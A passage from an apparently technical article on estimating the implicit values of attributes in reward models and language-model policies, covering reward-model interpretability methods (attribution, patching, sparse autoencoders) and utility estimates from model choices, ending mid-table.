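More varied data can resolve some of these cases. Prompts that ask for three examples in 50 words, or for one example in 300, separate the value of examples from the value of length, as long as the weights are the same for all prompts. Using different judges can help expose habits. If the same people judge with and without time pressure and the value of brevity changes, habit or attention probably accounts for part of it. As with Brown's cities, though, this comparison assumes that the underlying values stayed the same.

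Watching an agent in a second environment can remove most of the freedom in $V$, because the reward must satisfy the equation above in both environments. That gives one condition for every state and action, with only two unknown values per state, so if the environments differ enough, only a constant remains undetermined. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of data narrows the set of possible rewards whenever each rules out rewards the other allows. But most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps, so a new environment may help more than a new kind of question.

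### Refitting with different seeds

A practical way to find undetermined values is to retrain the model with a different random seed and see which values change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) popularised this as a stress test for models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each. On summaries and dialogue, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must have been near-ties, but models with other pretraining seeds also gave the winners much lower scores than the model that had picked them. These models were small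 by current standards, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Across five seeds, the overall score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011, while the score on questions with several equally good answers varied by 0.072.

Coefficients can also vary with the sample of prompts. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fitted weights for 75 features on different samples of 2,000 prompts. Between samples, 77–80% of the weights kept their sign, compared with 50% for random signs. But two samples shared only two to four of their five most important features, so a top-five list from one sample depends partly on which prompts were drawn.

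The refits should vary whatever might be determining the values that the comparisons leave open. Resampling the prompts measures sampling error in the regression, but not how differently the reward model might have come out. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on a single frozen language model, which takes little compute because each head has only 2,048 weights. But all ten heads share whatever the language model learned or missed in pretraining, so an analyst has to change the base model to see differences like the one between "love" and "freedom". It's also better to compare exchange rates, or score differences for a fixed set of rewrites, than raw coefficients, since two refits can differ in scale without differing in any way that matters.

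Values that change from one refit to the next are not safe to report, but even stable values may be undetermined. With the 50-word examples, a regression with a small penalty returns 0.8 per example and 0.4 per hundred words whatever the seed, until someone changes the units or collects a response with padding.

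## Reading attribute values from the reward model's internals

Comparisons leave many attribute values undetermined, but a trained reward model is a fixed function, so an analyst with its weights can trace how it computes each score. The last step of that computation is already a sum.

### An exact split into blocks

The reward head computes $r = w \cdot h + b$ from the internal state $h$ at the final token. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, $h$ is a sum too. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total. With $L$ layers, attention outputs $a_\ell$, MLP outputs $m_\ell$ and an initial representation $h_0$ of the token,

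$$h = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell), \qquad r = b + w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big).$$

A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks, so its score is the sum of 64 block terms, a term for the initial representation, and a constant. Subtracting one response's terms from another's splits the gap between their scores in the same way. Nadaf's software runs this method, called component attribution, in about ten seconds per pair of responses.

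Real models normalise the total before it reaches the head, so a block's contribution to the score can differ from the effect of removing it. In a simplified example, one block writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the model divides the total by its length. The total (3, 4) has length 5, so with $w = (1, 1)$ the score is 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4. Without the first block, the total is (0, 4), with length 4, and the score is 1. The first block contributed 0.6, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.4, because dividing by 4 instead of 5 raises the other block's contribution from 0.8 to 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that, in language models, the final normalisation offsets around 30% of the direct contribution of an attention head (a part of an attention block) on average.

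### Contributions and effects

The blocks also depend on one another. For example, an early block might detect whether an answer is correct and write the result into a part of the state that the reward head ignores. A late block might then use this result to add 3 to the score of a correct answer. Attribution would give the late block 3 and the early block 0, but removing either would lower the score by 3. If the model also had a backup block that adds 3 whenever the late block doesn't, removing the late block wouldn't change the score.

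A block's term in the sum is its *direct effect*, the part that goes straight to the output. Its *total effect* also includes the changes it causes in later blocks' outputs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, a later attention layer often made up for part of the loss. Late MLP layers, which had been counteracting the model's top answer, also did so less. The total effect was therefore smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, which have few blocks after them to respond.

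### Swapping blocks between two responses

Activation patching measures total effects in a reward model. Nadaf's version has four steps:

1. Run the model on the preferred response and record the score.
2. Run it on the rejected response and save the output of every block.
3. Run it on the preferred response again, but replace one block's output with the saved one and let all later blocks recompute.
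4. Record how much the score has changed.

Doing this for all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair. Nadaf did it for two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, ArmoRM and a model from the company Skywork. He ranked the blocks once by the size of their attribution and once by the size of their patching effect. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order.

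| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf concludes that attribution doesn't predict causal importance, but each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. Other parts of the study used about 695 pairs per model. For ArmoRM, the attribution is also only approximate, because it leaves out the model's gate.

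The Skywork helpfulness pair raises further doubts. Attribution ranked the last three MLP blocks highest, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Patching those blocks had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP block had an effect of 30.31 points. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate for late blocks but nothing can replace the early ones. This can't explain the result for the last MLP block, because only the normalisation and the reward head come after it. Replacing its output at the final token should change the score by roughly its attributed 5.60 points.

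The copying rule may explain why patching the last block did nothing. The software copies outputs position by position, up to the length of the shorter response, so if the rejected response was shorter, the final token kept its original output. The rule could also inflate the early effects. After the prompt, the two responses have different words in the same positions, so swapping an early block mixes the words of one response with the processing of another. An effect of 30 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected responses in this category.

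Attribution and total effect can differ, as the backup block shows and as McGrath and colleagues found in a language model. Nadaf's correlations give little evidence of how much they differ in reward models. A cleaner experiment would use many pairs of responses that differ in a single word, such as the number in an answer, so that all positions match.

Even a perfect measurement of each block's effect wouldn't give attribute values, because blocks don't correspond to individual attributes. In the Skywork model, the ten blocks with the largest contributions were nearly the same for pairs about helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The overlap between any two of these top-ten lists was at least 0.82, where 1 means identical. In ArmoRM, which has separate scores for different attributes, the overlap was 0.43 to 0.67.

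### Directions for concepts

Researchers look for directions in the internal state that correspond to attributes. Nadaf took pairs of texts with and without a property such as hedging, subtracted their internal states, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$. The cosine similarity between $v$ and the reward weights $w$ is the concept's *alignment* with the reward. Nadaf then added multiples of $v$ to the state and recorded the score. In the Skywork model, the score changed linearly with the amount added for each of six concepts. For agreement, it rose by 1.002 points per unit.

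Nadaf takes the straight line as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But by default the software adds the direction at the final layer, where a straight line is almost guaranteed:

$$w\cdot(h + \alpha v) + b = r + \alpha\,(w\cdot v).$$

Only the normalisation could make this line curve. The slope is the alignment multiplied by the length of $w$ and a factor from the normalisation. For all six concepts, the slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the alignment, so adding the directions gave almost no information beyond the alignments.

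At an earlier layer a straight line would be more informative, but it still wouldn't show that directions combine additively. Let $x$ be the distance moved along a correctness direction, $y$ the distance along a confidence direction, and $r = xy$. With $y$ fixed, the score is a straight line in $x$, and with $x$ fixed it is a straight line in $y$. Starting from $x = y = 0$, moving one unit in either direction changes nothing, but moving one unit in both raises the score by 1. The four-response test works for directions $u$ and $v$ too:

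$$r(h+u+v) - r(h+u) - r(h+v) + r(h) = 0.$$

Apart from the normalisation, this holds for every pair of directions at the final layer. However, the internal state may already contain interactions between attributes of the text.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that happens to test additivity at earlier layers. They wrote 500 responses, each both with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) and as plain text, and averaged the differences between the internal states for the two versions. They then subtracted this average from the state of every response that a reward model scored. If the later layers were additive, this would change both scores in a pair by the same amount, and the model's choices would stay the same. Instead, the average accuracy of six reward models fell from 67–71% to 48–60%, where guessing gives 50%. The effect of the subtraction must therefore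 depend strongly on the rest of the state, at least for changes this large.

The names of directions also need checking. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet the confidence direction (0.261) and the hedging direction (0.245) both had positive alignment with the Skywork reward. This may be because the example texts for both concepts shared some other property that the model rewards. The verbosity direction also had positive alignment, but when Nadaf scored short and long versions of the same content, the short ones scored higher. That comparison used only three pairs, so the conflict is a reason to test more pairs.

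### Sums of sparse features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given a list of concepts. It learns to rebuild the internal state from a large collection of directions $d_i$, called features, while using only a few of them for any one text:

$$h = d_0 + \sum_i z_i d_i + \epsilon, \qquad r = \text{constant} + \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot\epsilon.$$

The activation $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present and is zero for most features, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the state that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Each feature has a fixed weight $w \cdot d_i$, which looks like the implicit value of an attribute. Whether it is one depends on how well the feature matches its name, how much of the score the features cover, and what else changes when someone adjusts the weight.

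Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model, SARM, in which the error term disappears. They first trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama language model, using the state at the end of each sentence in a large collection of web text. They then discarded all layers above the middle, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the activations, and trained the lower layers together with one weight per feature on pairwise choices. The score is

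$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. The sum is exact, but it is over features, not attributes of the text. A feature counts only if it is among the 192 strongest, so adding a joke to an answer could push out a feature for clarity.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on preference data instead of a reward model's internals. They used a separate model to turn each response into a text embedding, a list of numbers that captures the text's meaning, and trained an autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The autoencoder had only 32 features, with about four active per pair. For each feature, they then fitted a separate logistic regression that predicted people's choices from that feature and the difference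 in length between the two responses.

### How well the names fit

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name SARM's features from texts that activate them. Some names fit well, such as "Harmful actions and advice" for a feature with a negative weight. Others cover only some of the examples. A feature named "Ethical considerations" was also active on a sentence inviting the user to ask more questions, and one named "Derogatory and offensive" was active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the autoencoder's training guarantees that its features match human concepts.

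A feature's name can be wrong even when its examples have an obvious pattern. One of Sun and colleagues' formatting features had all its strongest activations on the asterisks that mark bold text, but a language model described it as being about sections that highlight key features of items. In *SparseRM* (2025), a reward model built on selected features, only four of the top ten features for judging truthfulness had descriptions directly related to whether a statement is correct.

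Movva and colleagues tested their feature names on new data. One language model named each feature after seeing five pairs in which it was strongly active. Another read 300 further pairs and judged, from the name alone, which response in each pair had more of the feature. They dropped features whose activations didn't correlate significantly with these judgements. On average 19.6 of the 32 features passed, and the mean correlation across features was 0.33, so a typical name describes its feature only roughly. Principal components of the same embeddings did much worse, with a mean correlation of 0.13 and 4.9 usable names out of 32. This is another reason to doubt that the principal components in Luo and colleagues' reward model correspond to separate values.

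An accurate feature name can still suggest the wrong reason for a preference. In the Community Alignment data, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than responses that emphasised it less. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues think it more likely that sustainability was irrelevant to what these users had asked than that they disliked it. If they are right, relevance is an omitted attribute that biases the estimate for sustainability. Fitting each feature separately makes such bias more likely, since only length is held fixed.

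The weights also depend on the dataset. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Community Alignment annotators disagreed most about formatting. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator a personal weight on this one feature improved predictions slightly, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal terms on the same dataset.

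### How much of the score the features cover

SARM's features fully account for its score, with little or no loss of accuracy. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting weights and trained the model in the same way, the model still scored 68.4. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the features have a clear meaning.

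Accounting for the score is also harder with named features alone than with all the features. GPT-4o could name only features that were active in the data it saw, and SARM has others. These unnamed features still contribute to the score when they are active, so an analyst who lists the named contributions should also report how much of the score gap between responses those contributions leave unexplained.

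The error term can be substantial in an existing reward model. Sun and colleagues took autoencoders trained on the original Llama model and used them to rebuild the internal states of reward models derived from it. In the first ten layers, replacing the true state with the rebuilt one changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, even with no features switched off. The errors were far larger and more erratic in later layers, probably because reward training changed those layers most. A one-point error in the score of only one response can turn an even choice into a 73% preference, though the error cancels if it is the same for both responses.

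Movva and colleagues' 32 features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, counting those whose names failed the test. The comparison also favours the features because the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers. Text embeddings probably contain little information about correctness, so the gap would likely be larger on maths or code.

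### Changing one feature

In SARM, multiplying a feature's weight $w_i$ by a constant $c$ changes a response's score by $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$ and doesn't affect the other features. Whether this changes only the attribute the feature is named after depends on which responses activate it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one safety feature, selected using a method from *SAFER* (2025) that compares activations between chosen and rejected responses. Changing the feature's weight clearly raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts, while the scores of all other responses hardly changed as a group.

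This result is encouraging, but it covers only one feature and rests on two histograms. If the feature represented refusals, increasing its weight would also reward refusing harmless requests. A few such refusals among thousands of other responses wouldn't visibly change a histogram. Scoring refusals of harmless requests separately would show whether it does.

In a more detailed test, Sun and colleagues used their pairs of formatted and plain responses to find the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, and set them to zero. They then measured accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the right answer has better, equal or worse formatting than the wrong one. The table averages their results over the six reward models.

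| Right answer's formatting | Original models | Ten features off |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Equal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Worse | 46.2% | 53.5% |

If the ten features affect only formatting, the top row should fall, the bottom row should rise, and the middle row should stay the same. The results nearly match this, and the one-point drop in the middle row may come from rebuilding the states imperfectly. But the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank only from 42 points to about 30, so most of the models' dependence on style must come from other features.

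The same features can have a different role in another model. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in the Skywork model and switched them off in Tulu, a reward model built on the same version of Llama. Tulu's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% when the answers had equal formatting, and from 91.9% to 54.2% when the right answer had better formatting. The features still responded to formatting, but they apparently also contributed to Tulu's scoring of content.

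Sun and colleagues selected features by how they varied with formatting, then tested them by switching them off. Many analysts stop after the selection step. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why this is risky. Running a model on texts shows only how it responds to the internal states those texts produce. Two models can respond identically to all of those states but differently when someone edits a feature and creates a new state. Similarly, if every example has 50 words, different values for examples and length can fit equally well. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even the sign of the edit's effect can be undetermined.

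They also measured the problem in four combinations of language model and autoencoder. When switching a feature off changed the output, a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation predicted the correct sign of the change in only 17–35% of cases. One reason is that the regression used only the final token, so it predicted no change for a feature active only at earlier tokens. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the model's actual state, predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt, and the method applies directly to reward models, whose output is a single number.

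A gradient can predict how an edit to a feature will change the score, but it doesn't show whether the feature is named correctly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between how interpretable autoencoder features are and how useful they are for steering a model, so both need testing. For a reward model, an analyst can change the feature's weight and rescore pairs of counterfactual rewrites. If a feature is correctly named "politeness", changing its weight should change the score gap between polite and blunt versions of an answer, but not the gap between long and short versions or between right and wrong ones.

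Another option is to change the training data. Movva and colleagues took the Arena pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest, reversed people's choices in up to 1,000 of them, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its accuracy on the other parts didn't change significantly. The feature could therefore be used to find the choices that were training the model to prefer unsafe answers, but the experiment didn't test whether the feature's estimated weight was correct.

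## Looking for attribute values inside a policy

An analyst who splits a reward model's score into attribute values knows what the values should add up to. A policy outputs only text, so the analyst has to infer its reward, if it contains one. Researchers have tried three methods: comparing the policy's output probabilities with those of the model before training, fitting a utility function to the policy's choices, and searching its activations for signals that predict reward. Any of the three results can be called the policy's internal reward, but a policy could have one without the others.

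### The reward implied by output probabilities

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

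where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x),$$

and substitute the result into the first expression. It becomes $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty that disappears only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses the same equation to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

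The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels when an analyst compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}.$$

If the reward is additive, training therefore changes the log-odds additively, and the four-response test for interactions applies to these changes. Suppose a reward gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for an explanation, $\beta$ is 1, and the model can give only four answers (the numbers are invented):

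| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with explanation | 10% | 38.9% | 1.36 |
| Correct, without explanation | 30% | 42.9% | 0.36 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 20% | 10.5% | −0.64 |
| Wrong, without explanation | 40% | 7.7% | −1.64 |

An explanation adds 1 to the reward whether the answer is correct or wrong, so the interaction between explanation and correctness is zero. An analyst who looked only at the trained policy would find an interaction of −0.41 in its log-odds. That interaction was already in the reference model, which explained its wrong answers more often than its correct ones.

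An analyst can apply the test to a real policy without sampling, by giving both models the same four texts and adding up the log-probabilities each model assigns to the tokens. But the analyst needs access to both models, and the result reflects everything that changed between them, including any training that used no reward.

The formula also describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum, and developers usually stop earlier. More fundamentally, the equation assigns an implied reward to *any* two models, even if the second only learned to imitate a collection of essays. The existence of an implied reward is therefore no evidence that anything in the policy works as a reward. An experiment could confirm or refute that the implied reward is additive in a given list of attributes, and that it predicts the policy's behaviour on new prompts.

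### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Fitting a utility function to choices needs only the policy's answers, so it works with closed models too. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) adapted a survey that Masiero and colleagues used in 2015 to estimate what guests at a Hong Kong hotel would pay for different features. They combined seven attributes into 480 possible rooms, priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and paired the rooms at random into 240 choices. For each choice, they told a language model that a user relied on it to make all their decisions, described the two rooms and asked it to answer A or B.

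They then fitted a logistic regression with a constant for option B. The willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the coefficient on price, with the sign reversed. The table gives the results in Hong Kong dollars. The second number in each pair comes from a repeat with the order of the rooms swapped.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
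| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

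All three models valued club access and refunds more than the guests did, and the view less. Gemini's values changed least when the order changed, whereas GPT-4o's value for the view tripled. Several smaller models gave no usable estimates; Llama 3.2 3B, for example, always chose the first room.

The additive model fitted well, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini, where 1 is a perfect fit. But Reusens and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the answers. If a weighted sum and a fixed bonus for position determined every choice, the regression could fit all 240 choices perfectly. So even Gemini made some choices that no weighted sum of these attributes reproduces. Curved effects of price or floor, or interactions between attributes, might explain them. The study didn't include product terms, which could help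 distinguish the two.

The wording of the descriptions strongly affected the values. When Reusens and colleagues removed the detail that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by almost half in every model. Part of that drop is reasonable, because a club that may not serve breakfast is worth less. When they praised the harbour view for its sunsets and the boats of famous people, the value of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models, which is harder to justify.

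Information about the user had even larger effects. When the user was on a business trip and the employer paid for everything, Gemini's implied willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, almost thirty times the price of the most expensive room. The figure is so large because the calculation divides by the price coefficient, which is close to zero when the user has little reason to care about the price. The models were choosing for someone else, so the fitted weights describe a guess about the user's wishes and aren't evidence of what the policy would choose for itself.

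### Sharing money with another player

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, had models make choices in their own name. In the dictator game, one player offers a share $p$ of a pot of money to another. If the other player refuses, the first keeps the whole pot, so a selfish player offers nothing. Cook and colleagues fitted the utility

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha \max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta \max(2p-1,\,0),$$

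in which $\alpha$ is the dislike of getting more than the other player and $\beta$ the dislike of getting less. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the training penalty.) The utility is additive in the player's own payoff and two measures of inequality. It isn't additive in the two players' payoffs, since inequality depends on the gap between them.

For offers below one half, $v(p) = (1-\alpha) + (2\alpha - 1)p$. The best offer is zero if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and half the pot if it is above 0.5. For eight of the nine models with estimates, $\alpha$ was between 1.5 and 3.7. Cook and colleagues cite a corresponding figure of about 0.4 from experiments with people. All eight estimates predict an even split, so the differences between them depend on how widely the offers were scattered and on the assumed form of the noise.

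The role described in the prompt could change the offers greatly. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised the first player. It offered 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as the player, and 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then told it to act as that player. No single $\alpha$ can account for these offers, because the best offer is either nothing or half. Phi 4 offered about half in all three cases, and Gemma 3 always offered nothing. Models shifted towards keeping more when the prompt hid the social context, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange.

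A model can also base its offer on knowledge of the literature. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That is a good argument in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game the first player loses nothing if the offer is refused, so the model was probably drawing on results from the wrong game. The regression still attributes its offer to a dislike of inequality.

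### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 options ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers showed each selected pair in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry with normally distributed noise:

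$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is an option's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The utility model fitted the choices of larger language models better. Those choices also contained fewer cycles, in which a language model picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. In the largest language models, the chance of a cycle among three options was below 1%. These results are good evidence of a consistent ranking, but they are no evidence of additivity, because the utility model fits a separate average utility for each option and doesn't require it to be a sum of attribute values.

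To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues described options as $N$ units of a good, such as $N$ lives in some country, and fitted a curve to each good:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

An exchange rate is the ratio of quantities at which two curves give the same utility. If goods $i$ and $j$ have the same slope $a$, one unit of $j$ is worth $e^{(b_j - b_i)/a}$ units of $i$. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantities. By this method, one life in Japan has about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten lives in the United States.

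Because utility is logarithmic in quantity, a weak preference can produce an extreme exchange rate. A rate of ten to one requires a utility gap of only $a \ln 10 = 2.3a$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 for every option and $a$ is 0.1, so the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices. Given a choice between one Japanese life and one American life, the model would choose the Japanese life only 56% of the time. If $a$ were 1, it would do so 95% of the time at the same exchange rate. A report of an exchange rate should therefore also give the choice probability at equal quantities.

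The exchange rate is also not enough to predict choices between packages that mix several goods, unless we assume that the utilities of the goods add up. These questions offered only one good or the other, so indifference between ten of the first and one of the second can be established without assuming anything about how utilities combine.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such utilities hold across tasks. They asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

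That figure should be read with caution. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set at zero, so unlike Mazeika and colleagues' rate, it isn't a number of lives. The ratio becomes erratic when its denominator is close to zero. The highest of five noisy estimates would also exceed the lowest even if the task had no effect. Two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

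Other results suggest that the effect of the task is real. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task significantly altered its choices in 37% of the comparisons between settings, but paraphrasing the question did so in only 10%. Among the 50 outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay, but for none when there was no task.

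### Value signals in activations

An analyst with the policy's weights can try to decode a reward directly. Most such work looks for a *value*, which is the reward a policy is expected to earn from its current position onwards. A value depends on the policy's ability as well as on what earns reward. The same chess position can have a low value for a beginner and a high one for a grandmaster, even though both get the same reward for winning.

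In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal state whether the model would solve a problem. They then removed the coordinates with the smallest weights and found that less than 1% of them, which they call value neurons, were enough for the prediction. A second group, the dopamine neurons, predicts how much the chance of success changes with each step of reasoning.

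In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero lowered accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Removing the same number of random coordinates left it at 74.6%. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. Xu and colleagues caution that some of these neurons may simply have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could disrupt reasoning whether or not they represent value. A pruning method that takes activation size into account also reduced accuracy, to 65.8% on average and to 48.2% in one layer.

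*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, a training method that uses a similar signal. Reinforcement learning is more stable if the developer subtracts a baseline, the expected reward for the prompt, from the reward of each response. A separate value model can estimate the baseline, but it roughly doubles the computing resources that training needs. POISE instead predicts the baseline with a linear regression on the policy's own internal states and measures of its uncertainty. Its predictions were often more accurate than those of a separate value model the same size as the policy. Choi and colleagues report that POISE outperformed DAPO, a leading training method, on a mix of six subjects.

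POISE's baseline is the same kind of quantity as the prompt constant $c(x)$, which drops out of every comparison between responses. Even a perfect baseline would show only how well the policy does on each question, not whether length or politeness earns reward. The value neurons have a related limitation, because Xu and colleagues trained the probe to predict correctness, the reward they had chosen. The probe therefore couldn't have revealed that the policy was optimizing for something else.

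Even a value that distinguishes between actions may not control them. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three language models as agents in a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents often went round in circles. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the best available action from the agent's internal state, and compared the probe's pick with the agent's own choice:

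| | Agent wrong, probe right | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of states | 0.1–1.8% of states |
| WebShop | 40–44% of states | 8–13% of states |

The agents' internal states therefore contained enough information to choose better actions. This doesn't show that the agents had worked out the better actions themselves, because the researchers trained the probe on the right answers. A signal can be easy to decode and still have little influence on behaviour, just as a reward model's block can have a large attributed share and a small causal effect.

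Luo and colleagues pushed the agent's activations in the probe's direction and found small and inconsistent effects on its choices. They then learned a second direction, using the way activations changed when the values of the actions changed. Pushing in this direction had more consistent effects, and using it together with the probe raised one agent's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452. So the direction that best predicts value needn't be the one that affects behaviour.

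The researchers defined value differently in the two environments, and the difference is crucial for anyone who hopes to split a value into attributes. For WebShop, they estimated a click's value by letting the agent continue from it 40 times, which measures how well that particular agent would do. For the grid, they used the shortest route to the goal on the map seen so far, which measures how well an ideal agent would do.

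### When values add up

Suppose the reward at each step is the sum of a reward for speed and a reward for readability. If the policy is fixed, its expected total reward is the sum of its expected rewards for the two attributes:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi_{\text{speed}}(s,a) + Q^\pi_{\text{readability}}(s,a).$$

The same equation generally fails for optimal values, as Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars explained in 2003. The optimal value for each attribute, such as speed or readability, is calculated as if the agent will pursue only that attribute from then on.

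For example, a coding agent can keep the current design and earn 6 points for speed and 6 for readability. Or it can choose a rewrite, and must then pick between a version that earns 10 points for speed and 0 for readability and one that earns the reverse.

| | Speed | Readability | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
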